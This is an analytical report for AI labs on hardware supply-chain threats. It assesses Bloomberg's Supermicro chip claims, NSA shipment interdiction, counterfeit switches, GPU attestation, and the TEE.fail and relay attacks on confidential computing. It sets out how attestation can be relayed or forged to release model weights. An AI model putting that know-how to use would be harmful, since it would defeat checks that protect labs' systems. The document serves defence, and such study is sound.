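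The absence of any publicly known altered board is weaker evidence against the report if the attackers altered only a handful and investigators collected them all. But Bloomberg reported almost 30 affected companies, and the more victims there were, the harder it is to explain why no board has become public. Every one of those companies would also have had to keep the secret through changes of staff and government, even though 17 people were willing to talk to reporters.

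### Apple's bad update

Apple did have a security problem with a Supermicro server, which The Information reported in February 2017, more than a year before Bloomberg's article. A Supermicro executive and two people briefed on the incident at Apple said that Apple had discovered a possible vulnerability in at least one data center server in early 2016. Apple then stopped buying from Supermicro.

The executive was Tau Leng, a senior vice president who spoke on the record. MacRumors' *Apple Cut Ties With Supplier Super Micro Computer Over Server Security Concerns* (2017) gives Leng's account. Supermicro had a private site where large customers downloaded firmware updates, and the firmware at issue came from a networking chip maker. When Supermicro asked Apple which version it had installed, Apple gave a version number that didn't exist, then refused to provide more information. Leng also said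 that Apple had returned equipment it had ordered, according to AppleInsider.

An invalid version number suggests that the file wasn't one of Supermicro's official releases. Someone might have broken into the update site and replaced the file, but Apple could also have got it elsewhere or made a mistake about the number.

Apple's accounts are hard to fit together. In 2017 it denied finding infected firmware from Supermicro. In 2018 it said that in 2016 it had found an infected driver, software that lets an operating system use a device, on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs. It had concluded that the infection was accidental and not an attack aimed at Apple. Both statements can be true, because a driver isn't firmware. But The Information's sources described production equipment, including servers that handled some Siri requests, rather than one lab server.

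Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused this incident with its story about chips. In both accounts, the same customer stops doing business with the same supplier. Peters (2018) noted in *The Information had much of Bloomberg's Apple story 19 mos. ago* that the earlier report did not mention Chinese agents or a spy chip. Confusion could therefore explain Bloomberg's Apple claims fairly well, but not its detailed account of Elemental and Amazon.

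An even older report, from March 2016, complicates this explanation. According to 9to5Mac, it said Apple believed that unknown parties were intercepting its servers during shipping, rather than at the factory, and adding chips and firmware. Nobody blamed China in that version. A story about added chips at Apple was therefore circulating two and a half years before Bloomberg's article. It might have been an early sign of a real discovery, or a rumor that later reached Bloomberg's sources.

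### Bloomberg's second attempt

On February 12, 2021, Bloomberg reported in a follow-up that Chinese operatives had targeted Supermicro's products for over a decade. It said US intelligence had known about the attacks but kept quiet so that it could study them and develop defenses.

The article centered on three incidents, listed in a news report carried by Vumetric (2021). In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup. In 2014 Intel discovered that a Chinese group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies.

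These incidents differ from the discoveries at Apple and Amazon described in the first article. The first two incidents involved malicious code rather than an added component, so even proof of both wouldn't show that anyone had put extra chips on Supermicro's boards. Hidden startup code also takes an attacker much less effort than a custom chip, which makes the 2010 claim easier to believe.

Bloomberg's sources were somewhat better this time. Fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials said that Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for much of the previous decade. They described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents used warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers.

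Mike Quinn, a cybersecurity executive who had held senior positions at Cisco and Microsoft, told Bloomberg on the record that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips on Supermicro boards, as quoted in Vumetric's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). This is the best public testimony for the chips because Quinn gave his name and risked his reputation. His account is secondhand, so it supports the claim that Air Force officials believed there were added chips, but it doesn't show what they had seen or whether they were right.

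Reactions to Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up were divided. Schneier had rejected the first story, but in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) he repeated the main claims without expressing doubt. The follow-up gave him more reason to believe that the government had worried about Supermicro, though it didn't include the photograph whose absence had bothered him in 2018. Hackett (2021) was unconvinced, writing in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*.

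Supermicro (2021) called the follow-up "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about the supposed investigations, and that several of the agencies involved still used its products. It also quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments and told Bloomberg it could not confirm that an incident in the new article had occurred.

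Some of this reply is weaker than it sounds. An FBI team secretly monitoring a company's employees wouldn't tell the company, so Supermicro could be honest and still not know about the investigation. The NSA's inability to confirm an incident isn't a denial.

Supermicro came closer to agreeing with Bloomberg about Intel. It said that an Intel employee had raised a question many years earlier, which Supermicro couldn't verify but had acted on as a precaution. It also said it had long since replaced the update site mentioned in the article with one that used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Encryption protects a file on its way to the customer, but it doesn't stop someone who has broken into the site from putting malware there for customers to download.

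This and the Apple incident are two separate reports of bad code from a supplier's update site, one of them based partly on a Supermicro executive's account. Neither proves that attackers controlled Supermicro's site. But a compromised update site is much more ordinary than a secret chip, and it doesn't require a factory's cooperation.

Bloomberg built on its first story instead of retracting it. Supermicro was reviewing its legal options in December 2018, but its 2021 reply mentioned no lawsuit. Neither fact is strong evidence about whether the chips existed. A libel suit would have let Bloomberg's lawyers search Supermicro's internal records, which a company might want to avoid even if the story was false.

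### What to believe about each claim

| Claim | Fair conclusion | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny chip beside the BMC's flash could take control of a server | True in principle, though Hudson's version was large and unreliable | Repeated failure by skilled engineers to make a small, reliable one |
| Factories added such chips to Supermicro boards | Unproven and unlikely | An altered board that independent laboratories had examined |
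| Apple found the chips in 2015 | Very unlikely | An internal Apple report from the time, or an FBI record of Apple's call |
| Amazon found them at Elemental and in Beijing | Very unlikely | A second security report on Elemental, or a named person who handled a board |
| The attack affected almost 30 companies | No good reason to believe it | Confirmation from several of the companies |
| The FBI investigated people at Supermicro | Plausible | Unsealed warrants, or a clear FBI denial |
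| Startup code sent Pentagon data to China in 2010 | Possible but unconfirmed | A Defense Department report, or a copy of the code |
| Intel or Apple received bad code from a supplier's update site | Fairly likely, but who put it there is unknown | Either company's forensic report |

A photograph alone wouldn't prove that the chips existed, because the outside of a small component doesn't reveal what is inside it. Laboratories would have to open the part, show that it contained a circuit able to alter the BMC's data, and compare the board with Supermicro's design files.

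Even then, the discovery might not confirm Bloomberg's account of where the tampering happened. A part soldered to the surface could have been added in a warehouse years after the board left the factory. New copper wiring inside the board, or a chip between its layers, would be much stronger evidence of tampering at the factory, because either is hard to add to a finished board.

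## Who has been shown to tamper with hardware before delivery?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tampered with equipment in transit, according to its own documents. Sellers of counterfeit network equipment have done it too, and one went to prison. US export investigators have reportedly hidden location trackers inside AI servers, though the evidence comes mostly from unnamed people. Nobody has publicly linked any of these cases to an AI lab's own order.

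### The NSA's intercepted parcels

An NSA manager explained to colleagues in a top-secret article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010), how the agency intercepts servers and routers on their way to a target and redirects them to a secret location. Staff from the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), then install a beacon, an implant that later contacts the NSA's computers, before repackaging the device and sending it on to the customer. The article became public in May 2014. Photographs show people opening a box and working at a "load station", where they install the beacons. Schneier (2015) noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that the box was Cisco's.

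In January 2015, Der Spiegel published a fuller version that names one target, the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The altered devices were for its internet backbone. After several months a beacon made contact, and the NSA used it to explore the network. The agency discovered that the backbone also carried a mobile phone network, and it could now collect records of who called whom and where they were. It later reached other mobile networks in the region.

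The delay may include the time before someone installed the equipment. But if the delay came after installation, a buyer who monitored a new machine's traffic for a week would not have detected the beacon.

The document is strong evidence that the NSA did this, but it doesn't specify whether the beacons were chips or code. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document contained nothing about specific Cisco products or implant techniques.

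It also gives no number of operations. The manager called interdiction some of TAO's most productive work, which describes the value of the access, not how often the NSA did it. Der Spiegel's figures suggest that interdiction was a small part of the unit's work. TAO carried out 279 missions of all kinds in 2010, according to Silicon UK's *NSA ‘Intercepted PC Shipments To Install Malware’*. Der Spiegel also reported that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, the large majority of them over the internet (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2013). Even a small share of 85,000 could be thousands of machines, so these figures don't establish how common interdiction was.

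Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to false addresses so that an interceptor couldn't tell which customer a parcel was for. A lab could do the same for a spare network card, but this would be much less useful for truckloads of racks going to a well-known data center.

### The catalogue of implants

In December 2013 Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue of tools available to TAO. The entries date from around 2008 and include several tools for ordinary Dell and HP servers.

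One of them, DEITYBOUNCE, worked on four Dell PowerEdge models. It altered the BIOS, the startup firmware that UEFI replaced, so that the NSA's code could run while Windows loaded. The NSA could install it remotely or by interdiction. According to the entry reproduced in *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014), someone without technical training could install it with a USB stick.

Other entries involved added hardware. GODSURGE used a debugging connector, through which an attacker can rewrite the BIOS, on two of the same Dell models. According to Schneier's *IRONCHEF*, the tool of that name put an implant with a two-way radio in an HP ProLiant server. If the owner removed the NSA's software, the agency could use the radio to get back into the machine. The radio traffic wouldn't pass through a firewall, so monitoring the network wouldn't reveal it.

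The catalogue is good evidence that the NSA had these tools. DEITYBOUNCE's status was "Released / Deployed", which suggests that the agency had also used it, but the entry doesn't list the victims or the number of machines. The security company LevelBlue pointed out in a post on the hardware implants that nobody had come forward with a physical example. Another entry, IRATEMONK, which hides in a hard drive's firmware, has some independent support. The Finnish security company F-Secure reported that Kaspersky researchers had later detected related components.

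Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* found no indication in the catalogue that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or knew about the tampering. Dell denied working with any government to make its products vulnerable. The catalogue is compatible with that denial, because someone with physical access to a server could tamper with it using a USB stick, without Dell's help.

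These servers are now very old. A modern server's startup checks should reject an altered BIOS if they cover the BIOS, but they wouldn't necessarily detect an added radio.

### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to catch people diverting them to China. The authorities did this only with shipments under investigation. The report, which The Citizen carried as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others, who worked in the AI server supply chain, knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers.

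Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. It had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, from Dell and Supermicro servers.

The supply-chain sources, who provided the evidence for trackers inside servers, didn't know who had installed them or where along the route. The evidence that the government was responsible comes mainly from the two people with direct knowledge. The two accounts fit together well, but Reuters couldn't establish how often investigators used trackers. Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government program, and Supermicro wouldn't comment on one. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds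 trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

As early as 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. In a message quoted in a 2025 affidavit, someone told Shiwei Yang, a defendant in a smuggling case, to look carefully for a tracker on Quanta servers with Nvidia's H200 GPUs. The message is evidence that alleged smugglers expected trackers, but not that they found one. The charges against Yang, described in the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), were unproven when prosecutors announced them.

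A location tracker doesn't read a server's data, and a lab that isn't suspected of smuggling has little reason to expect one. The 2024 shipment matters because, if the account is right, someone opened new AI servers, hid devices in them and sent them on. A spy agency with the same access could have left something worse. A lab that finds an unexplained device in a server shouldn't assume that the device is only a location tracker.

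### A counterfeit switch with an added chip

In the fall of 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on some Cisco network switches, which direct traffic between computers, and the switches stopped working. They turned out to be counterfeit, and F-Secure took two of them apart to compare them with a genuine one (Janushkevich, 2020, *The Fake Cisco*).

In the first counterfeit switch, someone had attached a tiny extra circuit board under the main one after manufacture. Two of its wires supplied power, and two connected to the data lines of a small memory chip. That chip held the code for the security processor, which checks the other startup software.

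The added chip exploited a flaw in the genuine switch. The security processor reads its code from memory twice, first to check the signature and then to run the code. The chip let the correct code through for the check and changed some of it during the second reading. The altered code then accepted a bootloader that the counterfeiters had modified. That bootloader loaded Cisco's operating system and changed it in memory so that it wouldn't detect the counterfeit hardware.

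The operating system file stored on the switch was identical to Cisco's, so an owner who compared its hash with the published one would have found nothing wrong. The fraud was discovered only because the upgrade overwrote the modified bootloader.

This is much like the attack on a BMC that Trammell Hudson demonstrated in the laboratory, except that it worked reliably enough to sell. Bloomberg's claims about Supermicro boards are still unproven, but the switch shows that someone has used an added chip this way in a product that reached a customer.

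The makers of the second counterfeit redesigned the main board, so they didn't need to add an extra one. They also replaced the memory with an unidentified chip whose markings they had removed with a laser. Janushkevich thought they had either obtained Cisco's design files or spent heavily on copying the board. This is the best public example of tampering built into a production run, and it was done to sell cheap switches.

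F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch and expressed "a reasonable level of confidence" in that result. The result is more certain for the first switch, because the contents of the second one's unidentified chip appeared to be encrypted and the team couldn't analyze them. The counterfeits were still less secure than genuine switches, because bypassing the startup checks made it easier for an attacker who broke in over the network to keep access.

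### How counterfeits reached the military

Counterfeits also reach buyers with strong reasons to be careful. Onur Aksoy of Florida ran at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts that sold counterfeit Cisco equipment from China and Hong Kong. The US Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) reports that the business took in more than $100 million. Its customers included hospitals, schools and the military. Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighter jets. Aksoy pleaded guilty in 2023, so the evidence is strong.

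Most of the devices were older, cheaper Cisco models, some of them used or discarded. The counterfeiters modified them to look like newer ones, often adding pirated software and parts that bypassed Cisco's authenticity checks. They also copied the labels, manuals and factory seals. A customer who checked only the box and its seal could have accepted a counterfeit.

Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy had a lawyer answer at least two of the letters with forged documents. When agents searched Aksoy's warehouse in July 2021, they still found 1,156 counterfeit devices. Customers were most likely to discover the fakes when they failed or malfunctioned, as many did.

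A lab that buys servers directly from Dell or Supermicro avoids most of this risk for those servers. It is more exposed when it needs a switch or replacement part quickly and buys from a reseller.

### Relabelled accelerators

The 2025 cases involving accelerators are mainly about smuggling genuine chips. In December the US Department of Justice announced charges against Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. In *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the department alleges that Gong's workers removed Nvidia's labels from GPUs in US warehouses and relabelled them "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company. Another defendant, Yuan, allegedly helped organize sham inspections, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

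These are allegations, but in the same operation Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 GPUs worth at least $160 million. Court documents cited by The Wire China describe a $55.6 million order that Hsu placed with Lenovo for 300 boards carrying 2,400 of these GPUs. The smugglers could therefore get complete accelerator boards from an ordinary OEM.

Cases of this kind have continued. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) describes five US prosecutions, some involving relabelled goods. Prosecutors have also brought a case over dummy servers. The defendants allegedly deceived suppliers and officials, and a lab would be a victim only if diverted hardware came back onto the market. But workers who can relabel a GPU in a warehouse could also swap it for a used one.

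There seems to be no public case of a counterfeit data center accelerator reaching an AI lab. In the closest example, Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a consumer graphics card with a fake GPU chip and swapped memory. That fraud worked because the buyer expected a broken card. A lab would notice a dummy chip as soon as it ran a model, so a fraudster would do better to sell it a working chip that was used or of a lower grade, as Aksoy's suppliers did with switches.

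### Which target does a lab most resemble?

| Case | Best evidence | Access needed | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interdiction | Official document | One shipment on its way to the target | A late delivery, signs of repacking, unexpected traffic |
| NSA server implants | Official catalogue | The server itself, or a remote login for some tools | Changed firmware or an added part |
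| Trackers in AI servers | Unnamed sources | The packaging, sometimes the open server | The tracker |
| First counterfeit switch | Teardown | A finished switch and a workshop | An added board, or failure after an upgrade |
| Second counterfeit switch | Teardown | The board's design and a factory | Unmarked chips, or differences from a genuine board |
| Aksoy's equipment | Guilty plea | Suppliers and online shops | Early failures |
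| Relabelled Nvidia GPUs | Criminal complaint | A warehouse | Labels or papers that don't match the part |

A spy agency that intercepts one shipment can choose its victim and leave every other customer's machine untouched, so other customers have no tampering to report. Altering a production line takes more preparation and leaves many more altered units for someone to find. Commercial fraudsters also leave many units to find, but they care less about discovery because they have already been paid.

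A lab buying thousands of servers is most like the Syrian telecom company as a target for spies. It has something valuable that is hard to steal over the internet, and its deliveries go to a known place. Altering one machine could be enough to get into the network. The best choice might be a switch or a management server, which connects to many other machines, rather than a GPU server.

A large order also makes it more practical to alter servers at the factory, because a whole batch may be going to one lab. There is no public evidence that a spy agency has done this. But the NSA's interceptions became known only because secret documents leaked, so the lack of similar evidence about other countries' agencies is only mildly reassuring.

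Fraud is the more likely problem in an ordinary year. Criminals don't need to know the customer is an AI lab, and they already sell the kinds of network equipment a lab uses.

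## Can a buyer verify the accelerators themselves?

A buyer can get good evidence that an Nvidia GPU is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia released. That evidence would expose a fake chip or a cheaper model under a false label. It wouldn't reveal that someone had already used the GPU for a year, that the board around it had an extra part, or that the chip's designer or foundry had hidden something in its circuits.

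### How Nvidia's check works

Each Nvidia GPU gets a unique private key at manufacture, stored in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key. The company publishes few details of what happens next, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents and from intercepted traffic between an H100 GPU and its software.

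When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then combines its fused secret with hashes of that firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU uses its original key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The buyer runs a program called a verifier, which first collects five certificates. They link the attestation key to the individual GPU, then to the Nvidia facility that registered it, the GPU model and finally Nvidia's root certificate. Some come from the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the GPU. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

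Next, the verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the hashes in the report.

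The verifier looks up whichever firmware version the GPU reports, so old firmware with a known flaw can pass unless Nvidia has revoked it. A buyer should also set a minimum version.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that, besides the hashes, the result includes the GPU's model and identity, whether the random number matched, and whether the chip's debugging functions are on. These functions can let someone look inside a working chip, so they should be off in a delivered GPU.

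Nvidia offers an online verification service and a local verifier that the buyer can run. The local verifier is the better choice for a lab that doesn't want to rely on an outside company's server to check its machines, but it still depends on Nvidia's certificates and reference measurements. Another company's service may also depend on Nvidia. Intel's, for example, checks the CPU but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

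### Models and modes

Nvidia developed attestation for confidential computing, the mode that protects a virtual machine's data from the rest of the server. With the H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs, it needs a processor that has Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The Vera Rubin NVL72 uses Nvidia's own Vera processors instead. These are the main Nvidia options:

| Hardware | GPUs one protected machine can use | Encrypted links between GPUs |
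|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One, or eight in a special mode | No |
| B200 and B300 | Up to eight | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | One | Not applicable |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A full rack, according to Nvidia | Nvidia advertises protection across the rack |

Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200, encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs. Data travels between the GPUs unencrypted, as NVIDIA (2025) acknowledged in its release notes, so someone with equipment on the board could in principle read it. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

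It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does and that the H100 doesn't, but no Blackwell GPU was available to test in this mode. Nvidia's release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. The B200's memory is inside the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach it and would probably destroy the GPU.

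Confidential computing slows a model only slightly when it is answering users. In Nvidia's own test with a large Qwen model on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5% (NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*). It is harder to use for training, because the August 2025 release didn't work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data straight to and from GPU memory. Large training clusters rely on this feature, so a lab might not want to train in this mode.

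A lab that trains without confidential computing could still turn it on to attest every GPU on arrival, then turn it off before training. Switching it on or off takes a setting change and a reset. Nvidia recommends repeating attestation regularly, which would be more disruptive because the lab would have to interrupt training each time. Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described work on attestation outside confidential computing, including "out-of-band" checks that don't go through the server's main operating system. A lab should ask whether its exact model supports these checks.

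An AI server's switches and network cards need checking too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, BlueField-3, and the newest switch chip that connects GPUs. It doesn't list BlueField-4, the module in the standard Vera Rubin tray, so buyers of that tray should ask whether the module supports attestation.

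Much less public information is available about the alternatives to Nvidia. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* called Nvidia's system the only protected accelerator then entering large-scale use. AMD advertises firmware protection and integrity checks for its MI350 GPUs, but to use them a buyer needs a certificate chain, a verifier and published reference measurements for the firmware on the delivered chip. Google checks TPUs in its own data centers with its own systems. There doesn't seem to be a public tool for checking a TPU without Google's help, so an owner elsewhere, such as the financing vehicle that leases TPUs to Anthropic, would need Google to supply the evidence. The purchase or lease contract should include access to that evidence.

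### What can pass without being safe

A used GPU will pass the check, because its key and firmware are genuine and the check doesn't measure wear. A stolen or smuggled GPU will also pass, unless Nvidia has revoked its certificate. The check would catch a lower-grade GPU relabelled as a better one if the model in the chip's own record differs from the label.

The report also covers only the GPU, so the hashes wouldn't change if someone added a component to the accelerator board or altered the firmware in the server's BMC. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns buyers to establish the trustworthiness of the overall system rather than of one device. It also says that hardware makers provide ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping, which is too optimistic for a whole server. Platform certificates cover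 more of the machine, but they also miss unlisted parts.

The report can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. Nvidia says that once a GPU's private key is in the chip, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. It is less clear whether the GPU generates the key itself, as Google's Titan chips do, or gets it from factory equipment, where someone could have copied it.

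A valid report can also come from a different computer. The random number shows that a real GPU responded just now, but not that the GPU is in the server being tested. Malicious software on the server could pass the request to a GPU elsewhere and relay the response. Nertney and Gilson list relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve.

A buyer with the server on site is much better placed to verify its GPUs than a remote cloud customer. The buyer can run the verifier on a separate computer and disconnect the server from every other network during the test, so that the server can't reach a GPU elsewhere. The buyer should also confirm that eight GPUs give eight different identities, then run heavy work on all eight at once, because a single genuine GPU could otherwise answer for several fakes.

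### TEE.fail and the cost of a physical attack

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that showed how relaying works in practice. It defeated the trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that confidential computing creates, on current Intel and AMD server processors. It therefore also defeated the protection of the combined system that includes an Nvidia GPU.

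The attacker needed both physical access to the server, to put a small device between a memory module and its slot, and control of the main operating system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000, much of it secondhand. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Once an attacker is prepared, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

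The underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values without being able to read them directly. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to recover the secret key that authenticates a processor's attestation reports. The test machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it as trustworthy. With the key, the researchers could sign a report falsely claiming that any software they chose was running under protection.

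Researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from malicious software, but it didn't hide that memory from a device on the memory slot.

The researchers presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, along with a forged report for the processor, so they didn't have to break the GPU. Two applications accepted this evidence even though their workloads were running without any protection. One was an interface to a language model, which is close to what a lab would run.

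Two related attacks, WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham), had appeared shortly before and worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. TEE.fail mattered more for new servers because it worked with DDR5, the current type.

| Attack | Processors affected | What the attacker gained |
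|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4, among others | Protected data and the ability to defeat attestation |
| TEE.fail on Intel | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 | The key behind the processor's attestation |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Zen 5 EPYC | Keys used by protected software |

Neither processor maker promised a fix. Intel (2025) repeated that its protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and announced no planned mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that it couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

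The makers' position is reasonable for a server that never leaves a guarded building, but much less so for a buyer, whose server has already been in other people's buildings. Rack integrators have physical and administrator access for several days. In principle, one of them could use an attached device to recover a processor's key, then remove the device and ship the server with nothing added and no firmware altered. Someone who later broke into the server could use the stolen key to forge a report, and the lab's systems would release the key that decrypts the model weights. Nobody has publicly reported this happening to a delivered server, and the attacker would still need a way in after delivery.

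Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors that the owner knows are in a secure place. This stops an attacker from using a key stolen from another machine, but it doesn't help if the attacker stole the key from one of the approved processors before delivery. A lab can reduce that risk by also requiring that requests for the weights come from its own isolated network. It can also ask Intel or the OEM whether a processor's keys can be renewed on arrival.

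None of this makes confidential computing useless, because a remote attacker who controls only the BMC can't put a device on a memory slot.

### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits on China. The US government had just agreed to let sales resume.

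The regulator published little evidence. It noted that US legislators had called for location tracking in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It didn't publish suspicious firmware, images of a circuit or a recording of unexpected network traffic.

The first point was true. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would require location checks on exported chips. A bill requiring a feature suggests that the feature isn't already there, and the same goes for research proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of small circuits into future accelerators that would stop the chip unless it received regular authorization. Petrie had earlier proposed a version using firmware and the security hardware in existing chips. His work supports the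 claim that a remote shutdown is technically possible, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia had built one.

Nvidia denied the allegation immediately. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that including them would give hackers a way to attack everyone who used the chips. Nvidia had to deny the allegation whether or not it was true, but it also had a strong commercial reason not to build a backdoor, since the discovery of one would threaten its sales in every country.

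A social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the accusation on August 10, but no technical evidence for it is known to have followed. Later that month, news organizations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it. These were commercial consequences of the dispute, and China had its own reason to favor domestic chips.

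In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that owners can install to monitor their GPUs, including their location. This shows that Nvidia can estimate a GPU's location when the owner cooperates, but it isn't evidence of a secret function in the chip. The trackers that US investigators reportedly hid in AI servers aren't evidence about the H20 either, because they were separate devices.

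The accusation is therefore unproven, and there is no good public reason to believe it. But Nvidia couldn't have disproved it with attestation. Although the H20 supports the same attestation scheme as the H100, a function Nvidia had added deliberately would be part of the firmware or circuit that Nvidia declares correct.

Outsiders can't inspect much of either. Gu and colleagues tested which of an H100's control registers, the small memory locations through which software operates the chip, stay readable when confidential computing is on. Of about 4.2 million locations, 1,042 returned a value. Nvidia doesn't publish what those locations do, so the researchers asked it to explain. They also found that the encryption left some details of management commands visible to the host, and that an attacker could reorder or repeat those commands. These look like ordinary design weaknesses, and the researchers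 reported them to Nvidia. They couldn't assess the parts of the system whose code is closed.

A US lab has less reason than a Chinese company to fear Nvidia itself, but it should still consider a dishonest employee at Nvidia, an intruder in Nvidia's systems or a secret government order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for any security feature built into an AI chip. That paper is about rival governments checking on each other, which is a harder case than a lab buying servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also warns that existing AI chips may not resist a well-resourced state.

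The lab's best defense is to limit what a hidden function could do. If the accelerators have no route to the internet, a function that needs an outside command will probably never get one, and one built to steal data has nowhere to send it. Isolation works less well against a function that is triggered by the data the chip processes, or one that makes the chip fail after a certain date.

### Malicious circuits

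In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a foundry could hide sabotage in a chip by changing only the doping, the trace chemicals that make a transistor work. The wires and transistors would look the same under an optical microscope. In one example, the change could make a random number generator predictable while it still passed its built-in tests.

In 2016 a University of Michigan team added a tiny circuit to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The circuit slowly stored electrical charge whenever a program repeated an unusual operation. After enough repetitions, it gave an ordinary program full control of the processor. Normal tests were very unlikely to set it off, because ordinary software almost never produced the right sequence.

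Both demonstrations involved circuits far simpler than a modern GPU. An attacker at the foundry would have to find a useful place to make a change among hundreds of billions of transistors, and might not have documents explaining what each part does. An attacker among the chip's designers would have those documents and could make the change before anyone had a correct version to compare it with. An attack during design is therefore more worrying, although colleagues who review the design would have more chances to notice it.

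Finding a change afterwards requires destroying chips. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample to look for unauthorized modifications. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany tried this with an electron microscope on four chips from different manufacturing generations. They compared the images with design files that contained 40 deliberate differences and found 37. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, made with 28-nanometer technology. Nvidia's current GPUs use a process several generations newer, with much smaller features.

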